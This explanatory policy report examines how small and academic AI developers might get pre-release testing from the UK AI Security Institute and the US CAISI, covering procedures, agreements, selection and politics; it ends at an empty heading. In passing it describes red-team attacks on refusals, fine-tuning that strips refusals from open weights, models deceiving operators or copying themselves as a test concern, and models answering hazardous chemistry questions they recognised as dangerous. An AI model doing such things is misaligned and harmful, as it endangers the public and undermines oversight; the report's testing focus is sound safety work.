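# Access of small and academic AI developers to government pre-release model testing

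## What is government pre-release testing?

In government pre-release testing, a state body examines an AI model before its developer lets the public use or download it. Official texts often call this stage "pre-deployment". The testers look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also check whether a determined user can get past the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both do this, mostly under voluntary agreements with a few large companies. The EU AI Office has a different job, and it has legal powers over model developers.

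Startups, academic labs, nonprofits and volunteer communities train and modify capable models too, not just large companies. Some of these small developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download, run and alter. Outside testing matters at least as much to them as to large companies, because they have fewer people to test their own models and cannot take back weights they have published.

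### The three bodies

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. That November the government made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would evaluate advanced AI, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public, and that it was not a regulator. Its access to unreleased models depended on pledges. Leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access, and the department hoped they would extend that promise to the new institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It still describes itself as a research organisation inside the department, and it tests leading systems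 before and after launch.

The US institute has had three names in about three years. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, and the Department of Commerce directed it towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. Within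 weeks the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about its testing predate the change and use CAISI. Congress has never formally authorized the center, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* pointed out in June 2026. This helps explain why an administration can rename and redirect it so easily.

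The EU AI Office, set up in 2024, is part of the European Commission. It supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. Its authority comes from the EU's AI Act and does not depend on a company's consent. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model, demand access to it, fine the provider and, in a serious case, order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are for checking whether a provider obeys the law, not for giving developers a technical opinion before they publish a model.

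### A test, step by step

Suppose a university lab with twelve staff has trained a language model and plans to publish the weights in six weeks. Before then, the lab wants a government institute to test the model's biological and cyber capabilities.

The process starts with choosing a model, and under a voluntary system both sides have to agree to the test. The UK institute's founding scope would not exclude the lab. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included open-source systems and narrow systems built for one task if they had high potential for harm, so even a modest model specialised in biology could qualify. But the department also told the institute to concentrate on the most advanced capabilities, and a twelve-person lab may not have any. On the US side, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements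 with private-sector developers and evaluators among the center's duties. It does not mention universities, but that does not mean they are excluded, so the lab's position is unclear.

Testers can get access to a model by sending questions to it on the developer's own servers or by receiving its weights from the developer. They often want more than the public version. In its announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST explained that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers learn very little about what it knows, and a version with reduced safeguards lets them test that knowledge separately from the refusals. The US agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This may be the university lab's best reason to want a government tester,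 because a serious weapons test draws on secret knowledge of what a weapons-maker would need to learn, which twelve academics are unlikely to have.

The capability tests then measure what the model can do. Some are examinations with fixed questions, and others are tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice network. A harder kind of test measures uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what that person could do without it. Examination scores can be a poor guide to uplift, because a model may recite textbook biology without giving a novice any real advantage, or do poorly on an examination yet supply the one step a novice is missing. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group the model and a comparable group only ordinary tools, then comparing how far each group gets. The method is still unsettled. On 24 November 2026, CAISI opened a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices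 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. The university lab's result is therefore likely to depend partly on which method the testers chose. The UK institute's original remit went beyond weapons and hacking to include persuasion, bias and the possibility that a system might deceive its operators or copy itself.

Safeguard tests use the version of the model that the developer plans to release. Testers try to get past its refusals with automated attacks or prompts written by people. They may also test a single safeguard on its own, such as a filter that screens users' questions. A model can do well on safeguard tests and badly on tests for dangerous knowledge, or the reverse. Weak refusals may hardly matter in a model with little dangerous knowledge, while the safety of a very knowledgeable model may depend entirely on its refusals.

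The institute then reports its findings to the developer. In the US, evaluators from several agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. The findings do not certify that a model is safe. The UK government ruled out pass/fail tests from the start and warned that an evaluation might miss the upper limit of what a system can do. The findings can, however, identify specific vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some that were never made public. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

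After testing, the developer decides what to do. It can fix a fault and ask for another test, delay the release, add protections, or publish the model anyway. NIST wrote of "voluntary product improvements", and the AI Security Institute describes its role as supporting companies' safety decisions. Nothing in either institute's arrangements would prevent a university lab from posting its model's weights days after receiving an alarming report.

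### Neither institute can block a release

The UK has said explicitly since 2023 that its institute does not declare any system safe and is not responsible for the decision to release one. CAISI, the US center, is limited by its lack of authority. Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to heed it, although it has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

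A government can still stop a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, officials and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations had little influence on it. So the power to block lay with other officials, who used trade law to do it. Since CAISI's parent department has such powers, a small lab that submits a model could reasonably ask who else will see the results.

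Officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026). The account relies on these two sources, who both spoke anonymously. Critics in the article feared that political staff might alter or tone down findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center influence and money.

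The House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, H.R. 9363, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the center within NIST under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Such a statute would protect the center's existence but would not by itself give it the power to halt releases. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

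### Tests after release, and joint research

Announcements about these institutes tend to describe several activities as "collaboration" or "partnership". For instance, the agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 cover evaluation before release, assessment after release and other research. Only the evaluation before release can inform a developer's decision to publish a model.

The institute can assess a model after release without an agreement if the weights are public, because it can download them like anyone else. CAISI has done this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026, and NIST lists the assessment on CAISI's page. Such assessments can alert network defenders, inform buyers, and show a government how far foreign developers have come. The university lab might get one without asking if its model attracted enough attention, but only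 after making the release decision it wanted help with.

Joint research produces methods and tools, and need not involve a verdict on any unreleased model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes an example. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, worked with the center on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Results like these help future testers, but a lab that contributed questions to such a project would have a research partnership with the US government without having its own model tested.

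### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Most of the large companies' leading models run on servers that the companies control or rent. Users send questions and receive answers, but they never get a copy of the model. If someone discovers a month after launch that a model gives good advice on making a toxin, the company can add a filter, close accounts, retrain the model or switch it off. The fault does harm until then, but the company can address it for every user at once.

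Published weights work differently because each download is a complete working copy. If the university lab deleted its page an hour after posting, copies downloaded in that hour would keep working on machines the lab doesn't know about. The lab could release a corrected version, and conscientious users would probably switch to it, but anyone who wanted the dangerous version would have no reason to switch.

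Safeguards are also much weaker in this setting. Training stores a model's refusals in the same parameters as its knowledge, and a person who has those parameters can train the model further on compliant answers until it stops refusing. Filters that screen questions and answers are usually separate programs, so someone running the model on their own computer can leave them out.

Testing a reduced-safeguard version shows a company with a hosted model what could happen if its protections failed. If the lab plans to release the model's weights, that version is a fair approximation of what any skilled user will have soon after publication. The lab should therefore care most about the capability results, and a good score on refusals should reassure it much less than it would a company with a hosted product. Even the capability results may be too low, because users can add abilities through further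 training as well as remove refusals.

An open release cannot be recalled, but this matters little if the lab's model gives a would-be attacker nothing beyond what older downloadable models already give. The lab must test the model to find out, and the results can change the outcome only while the files are still private. Before publishing them, the lab could remove hazardous material from the training data and train again, publish a smaller model, or offer the model through its own servers for a few months and watch what people do with it.

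All of those take time, so the testing has to finish before the six weeks are up. If the lab needed two weeks to retrain the model and check the result, it would need the institute's report by the end of week four. Finding the right official, agreeing on terms, handing over a reduced-safeguard version, and running both sets of tests would all have to fit into those first four weeks.

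## Whose models does the UK AI Security Institute test?

Every unreleased model named in public accounts of UK AISI's testing comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Microsoft has also signed an agreement that covers testing. The institute's published selection criteria do not restrict testing to large developers, and one criterion favours developers who publish their models' weights. But the institute's main public pages do not explain how to submit a model, so a small developer would have to work out for itself how to get one tested.

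### How the institute says it chooses

The fullest account of how the institute selects models dates from February 2024, when it was three months old and had about two dozen researchers. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It would choose systems by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities, using measures such as the amount of computing power used in training and "expected accessibility". It did not define the second measure, which presumably means how easily people will be able to get and use the system. The institute called these measures proxies and hoped to replace them with more rigorous estimates.

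Most small developers cannot afford the largest training runs, so the compute proxy counts against them, but the accessibility proxy favours models that anyone can download. The institute also still included the openly released and narrow systems covered by its founding scope. It did not publish a threshold for either proxy or indicate how it would weigh one against the other, so a developer can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

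In practice the AI Security Institute chose models more narrowly. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explained that staff had spent the first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general-purpose ability. They could predict which systems those would be from scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to become more capable as developers train them with more compute. The explanation did not mention accessibility. The institute acknowledged that its approach "could miss other systems that may pose risk" and said it wanted a sounder method for identifying models that might make a worrying jump in capability.

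This approach would miss, for example, a fairly small model trained on specialised biological data. Such a model would use little compute and do badly on general examinations, yet it could be more useful to someone designing a toxin than a chatbot a hundred times its size.

Two other ideas in the October 2024 post might have helped small developers. The institute described testing in stages, with quick automated tests first and more intensive work only if the early results were concerning or surprising. A light first stage could in principle screen many more models, though the institute presented it as a way of meeting tight deadlines. The institute also suggested that a more sophisticated approach would retest a system after significant changes, including fine-tuning (further training) for a specific domain, but it did not promise to do this. Small developers often download a large company's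 model and fine-tune it for a field such as chemistry or medicine.

Official descriptions since then have been shorter. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute tests "leading AI systems". On its home page in October 2026, the institute told potential recruits that its staff had "priority access to top models". That month, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described the institute's access as resting on voluntary agreements with major developers. In a September letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute referred to its "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers".

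None of this withdraws the 2024 criteria or adds new ones. "Leading" and "major" describe the developers the institute already works with and don't necessarily exclude others. No title in the AI Security Institute's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, mentions the sounder selection method the institute hoped for in 2024, so the older statements remain the best guide for a small developer.

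### The Bletchley promises and the 2024 dispute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving the institute a legal right to see models would take legislation. Without that right, the institute depends on companies' pledges, and within months of its launch people were arguing about what the companies had pledged.

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety, according to Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government*. More companies took part in the testing session at the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI,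 OpenAI and xAI.

Sunak presented the outcome as an agreement to work together on testing new models before release. In the softer official statement, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of bringing the two sides together, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* described a firmer commitment from fewer participants, in which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily agreed before the summit to give the AI Security Institute pre-release access to their latest advanced models.

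In early 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, which had volunteered for testing, pressed the institute to say how long tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, The Verge Today's summary of a Financial Times report, describes these demands and also mentions that the institute had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra.

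That spring Politico reported that companies were not keeping the promises. According to a summary of the findings in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had done so. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

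In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), its chair wrote that the team had tested one frontier model before deployment, and that leading companies had shown "real engagement" with pre-deployment testing since Bletchley. He did not name the model. His account is compatible with Politico's claim that only Google DeepMind had cooperated, because he reported testing only one model and a company can engage for months without handing anything over.

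Whether any company broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. If Politico was right, OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen short of the commitment that the Ada Lovelace Institute described. Meta was not among the four companies in that account, and the Bletchley statement was vague enough that Meta could decline a particular test without clearly contradicting it. Outsiders had little evidence either way, because companies and testers usually do not discuss unannounced models.

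In September 2025, civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a novel way (Hersey, 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*). Google DeepMind had been the only company to come out of the 2024 dispute well.

### Who has given access before release

Tests of named models began to appear in late 2024, when the UK and US institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models together and share access to them.

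The AI Security Institute's relationships with the companies then became more formal, or at least more public. In September 2025 its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The institute announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December.

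A partnership with Microsoft followed on 5 May 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covered methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and some research on how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations, but did not mention unreleased models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* went a little further by including joint work to test the company's frontier models. A 2026 article from CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, listed Microsoft with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that had shared frontier models before deployment, but gave no example from Microsoft.

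The most recent case is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute published its results on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after the model went on sale. OpenAI said the testers had used a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Publication can lag well behind testing, so the dates below are those of the announcement or report.

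| Date | Developer and model | Evidence of access before release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google, Gemini Ultra | The Verge Today, second-hand |
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AI Security Institute, joint test with the US institute |
| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI, o1 | AI Security Institute, joint test with the US institute |
| 26 November 2025 | Anthropic, early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 | AI Security Institute |
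| 5 May 2026 | Microsoft, no model named | Microsoft, agreement only |
| 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5 (released 2025) | CEPA, which reported that OpenAI fixed more than a dozen flaws before release |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos | CEPA, which reported access while Anthropic was withholding the model |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | The Tribune, citing the AI minister on tests ahead of wider release |
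| December 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | TRT Haber, citing OpenAI |

The evidence is strongest where the institute itself described a test as pre-deployment. The Gemini Ultra entry is the weakest.

Even a company that has long worked with the institute may withhold a model. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to the September letter. It gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. By then, the White House had asked companies to let US agencies review new models first. British access was interrupted for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. When asked how lasting the restored access was, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed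 about the permanence of any outcome".

The institute has had difficulty getting large companies to hand over models that it badly wants to see. A small developer is likely to have a model ready to hand over but no assurance that the institute wants it.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Of five well-known smaller or open-weight developers, only Mistral AI, a French company that has published the weights of many of its models, has a documented link to the institute's testing. Mistral took part in the Bletchley session in 2023, but the institute has not since announced a pre-release test that names the company. It has not announced one naming Amazon, Inflection AI, Meta or xAI either, so size alone can't explain Mistral's absence.

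For the other four there is nothing in either the Bletchley list or the titles and summaries of the institute's posts:

- Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses
- Stability AI, the London company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion
- EleutherAI, a nonprofit that grew out of a volunteer community
- Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle that publishes training data and code along with its weights

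This evidence is thin because the summaries are only a sentence or two long and the institute does not name every model it tests. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported a total far above the handful of models the institute had named by then, and by 2026 CEPA put the total at more than 30. A small developer's model could be among the unnamed ones. The absence of a published test also does not mean that any of these five asked for one and was refused.

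Some other cases suggest that the institute will also work with smaller, specialised developers when it is interested in the risks of their technology. In February 2026 the institute announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and is much smaller than Google or Microsoft, to study the security and social effects of voice AI. The announcement's summary describes research and does not mention access to unreleased models.

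The institute has also evaluated several open-weight models from Chinese developers. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In the same month as that report, the institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The institute's summaries do not mention early access to any of the three. It probably tested them because they were close to the frontier, unlike most small developers' models.

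The institute's biological research may matter more to an academic lab. On 26 October 2026 it published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, though further training could undo it. General-purpose ability matters little in a protein model, so this work is closer to the broad definition of risk in the February 2024 criteria than to the narrower practice described in October 2024. It is unclear whether the research has changed which unreleased models the institute tests.

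### How a small developer could ask

The institute's home page and the text of its GOV.UK page contain no application form for model testing, and the titles of its posts up to late October 2026 include no call for models. A general web search also found no submission route. The institute has openly invited applications for other things, including research grants and a bounty for new evaluations. A private arrangement for small developers could exist, but they would have no obvious way to learn of it.

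Small and academic developers can write to the AI Security Institute. Its home page has a "Contact" item in the menu, and its *Privacy Policy* (2024) provides for using people's email addresses to answer their inquiries. Neither entitles a developer to a test or sets a deadline for a reply.

The directors of the AI Security Institute are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, and GOV.UK now lists it as part of that department. At the end of November 2026, the institute's own website still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a developer who relied on the website could easily write to the wrong ministry.

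The university lab with six weeks until release would probably do best to use the contact link to write to the chemical and biological team and copy in the directors. That team has just published on open-weight biological models, and its researchers could judge quickly whether the lab's model deserves attention. The directors are better placed to decide whether the institute can take on a developer with no existing agreement.

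The lab has a reasonable case under the 2024 criteria. It plans to publish the model's weights, so expected accessibility is as high as possible. Chemical and biological misuse was one of the two kinds of misuse the institute chose to focus on. A model that is very capable in a dangerous field can count as advanced even without broad general ability, and the institute has admitted that choosing models by general capability could miss risky systems. In late 2024, according to Hersey, the institute also wanted to work with more companies.

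Several facts make the institute less likely to test the lab's model. Twelve people are unlikely to have used enough compute to trigger an estimate based on scaling laws, or to have matched the best general-purpose models. The institute said in 2024 that it evaluated systems "developed by companies". That may only have described its usual work, but the officials Hersey cited were also talking about companies. An unfamiliar developer with an ordinary language model would be competing for staff time with the next release from OpenAI or Google. After the two Astra models solved its hardest cyber test, the institute said it planned further tests on models from other companies but did not name them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

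The lab should therefore state its specific reason for concern in the first few lines, rather than make a general request for a safety check. The reason might be a biology score well above that of any model people can already download. The lab should also include the training compute and the planned release date. If it has no such result, it has little reason to expect a test under the institute's criteria. The lab should also ask for an answer by a particular day, because the institute has published no response time and two weeks without a reply would use up half of the four weeks available for testing.

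## Who has a testing agreement with the US institute?

CAISI has announced testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has announced none with a small developer. The list may be incomplete because White House officials reportedly told the center to take down its May 2026 announcement of new signatories.

### The five companies

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, under the Biden administration, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within four months. MeriTalk reported that the center has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the two partnerships as "ongoing" under updated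 memoranda of understanding. A new administration may therefore want different terms from a developer that has already signed with CAISI.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. A day earlier, according to Axios, news had come out that the White House was considering closer oversight of AI models, possibly including clearance before release. Anthropic was also talking to officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government was worried about the most powerful models, and CAISI responded by signing up more of the large companies that build them. Chris Fall, then its director, said the new agreements would help the center "scale our work in the public interest".

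### Has anyone signed since May?

In June 2026 the administration emailed Meta to press it to submit its models for voluntary review, the New York Times reported, citing four people familiar with the request. Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, according to Reuters' summary of that report, which the Straits Times published as *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta told Reuters it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

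A web search found no later reports that Meta, Nvidia or Reflection AI had signed an agreement. Nvidia publishes open-weight models as well as making chips, and Reflection AI is a US startup working on open-weight models. NIST has not named Ai2, a Seattle nonprofit, as a signatory.

This is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier. If officials could have the May announcement taken down, CAISI could also have signed an agreement since then without announcing it. The description of Meta as the only major holdout would be true if Nvidia had a private agreement, but more probably the people who spoke to the New York Times didn't count Nvidia as a major developer of AI models.

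In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most powerful open-source model from the US. The News International's *Meta releases Muse Spark for Mac-optimized AI* does not mention a government test, but a short product story could easily leave that out, so it is unclear whether CAISI tested the model before release. If it did not, even a large American company could publish a leading open-weight model without CAISI testing it.

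Meta and Nvidia have both signed the White House accord of September 2026, but it covers how companies police themselves and is not a testing agreement with CAISI. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The commitments listed in the article do not include giving CAISI an unreleased model.

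Meta's case should worry a small developer with a deadline. The government approached Meta, which said it was willing, but more than four months later there was still no public sign of an agreement. Meta may have been stalling, or the two sides may have disagreed over terms that a small lab would accept immediately. But the university lab with six weeks until release has less to offer the government than Meta does and far less time to negotiate.

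### What "industry's primary point of contact" means

NIST said in May that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI systems. A startup could reasonably take this as an invitation to get in touch, since it is part of industry, its product is commercial, and CAISI's role covers testing.

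Because CAISI is the government's contact point for industry, a startup knows where to write. This has some value because several parts of the government have an interest in dangerous AI capabilities. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* listed the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence community among the bodies the center would work with. But the role does not oblige CAISI to test a model, or even to reply. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, CAISI would continue its predecessor's role as industry's main contact.

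Academic and volunteer developers have a weaker claim, since they may be neither "industry" nor makers of "commercial" systems. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, saw this wording as a move away from the old institute's mission of working with academia and civil society. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) adds that getting those groups' demands into NIST's work had been difficult even under Biden.

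The old institute had a wider range of partners. It worked with more than 200 academic institutions, industry leaders and international allies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). But these partnerships were for developing benchmarks and best practices. There is no sign that a university could use one to have its own unreleased model tested, so academics probably lost influence over methods, rather than access to testing, when the mission changed.

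NIST's May announcement contains no application form, call for models or selection criteria, and Axios and MeriTalk did not mention any in their coverage. The announcement uses the terms "frontier AI developers" and "leading U.S. AI labs" without defining them. By contrast, the UK institute published selection criteria in 2024.

A small developer's best argument for access is probably the center's remit. Investing News Network described one of CAISI's tasks as leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose national security risks. That description doesn't mention the size of the organisation that trained the model. If the university lab found that its model performed unusually well on hazardous biology, it could ask CAISI for a test on those grounds. This would be an exception to the pattern of agreements with large companies, but no published rule forbids it.

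Two other federal schemes appeared in the summer of 2026. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST launched an AI Technology Evaluation that grades models in selected areas on data their developers have not seen. The executive order of 2 June set up a separate voluntary review before release, though *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) cited reports that the review covers only closed-source models.

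### What "more than 40 evaluations" covers

In its May announcement, NIST reported that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The number of tests before release could be close to 40 or only a few, because "such" could refer to all the work covered by the agreements described in the previous sentence, which includes evaluation before release, assessment after release and other research.

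NIST did not explain what it counted as one evaluation, so 40 evaluations could mean 40 models or far fewer. It might have counted tests of a single model for cyber abilities, biological knowledge and weak safeguards as one evaluation or three. It might also have counted an early version and the finished model separately.

The developers are mostly unknown too. Until the day NIST published the figure, only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced agreements, so many of the pre-release tests were probably of their models. But other companies could have shared models informally, and CAISI could examine any open-weight model without its developer's help. By then, CAISI had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The total includes that evaluation only if "such evaluations" covers work done outside the agreements.

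NIST gave no figure for open-weight models, and the announcement names no small developer whose model CAISI tested. The total could therefore include several small developers' models tested before release, or none. It shows that CAISI has experience testing models, but a small developer cannot use it to estimate its own chances of being tested, because it doesn't show how many small developers asked, how many CAISI accepted, or how long they waited.

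### CAISI in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left in April after four days. The White House had abruptly asked him to resign, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

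The post still had no permanent holder on 8 November, when Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. PBS News ran the story as *AP sources* (2026), and La Nación ran it as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Companies with agreements can probably cope with this turnover better than outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with the center since 2024, and their staff presumably know whom to call about a test. A developer new to CAISI needs someone there with the authority and time to take on a new partner, and an acting director who also runs NIST may have little time. This difficulty is likely, but no report describes a small developer's request stalling because of it.

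The government tightened its restrictions on publishing in June. In the week after President Trump signed his executive order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. The center kept testing models internally. The same sources said White House officials had told CAISI before the signing to remove the announcement of the May agreements, though NIST had already sent the text in an email bulletin.

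The halt matters more to outsiders than to the companies whose models CAISI tests, because those companies can still receive their results privately. A small lab can see only what the center publishes. A detailed public report could show it which tasks government testers consider worrying, how models like its own performed and which attacks got past their safeguards. The lab could then run some of those tests itself. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control.

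CAISI still published some work after the June instruction, namely its assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and its draft on measuring uplift. A small developer can learn from all three, but none includes CAISI's pre-release findings on an American company's model. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still said the center had stopped publishing its research.

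CAISI's standing within the government also seemed to be weakening. In early June the White House published a national-security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some administration officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If decisions about testing move to other agencies, a small developer that writes to CAISI, industry's official contact point, may reach people who want to help but cannot arrange a test.

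OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Small developers might benefit if that succeeded, since a larger staff could test more models, but the extra staff could easily spend all their time on the five companies' releases. OpenAI can also use its agreement to tell officials directly what it wants from CAISI, while small developers have no agreement that would let them do so.

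The informal reporting line to the White House could help outsiders if it brought CAISI more money, as its supporters hope. The Associated Press story does not name the White House office or suggest that it chooses which models CAISI tests. In the same story, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. A developer without an agreement already has no published criteria, and more discretion would make it harder to predict whether CAISI would test its model.

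Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the same story what role government testing would play if the largest companies also set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside firms. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluators. If CAISI does less testing, large companies can pay for outside evaluations, but a university lab with twelve staff may not be able to. A private firm may also lack the classified knowledge that made a government test of the lab's biology model worth seeking.

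## Can a small developer use the US review framework of 2026?

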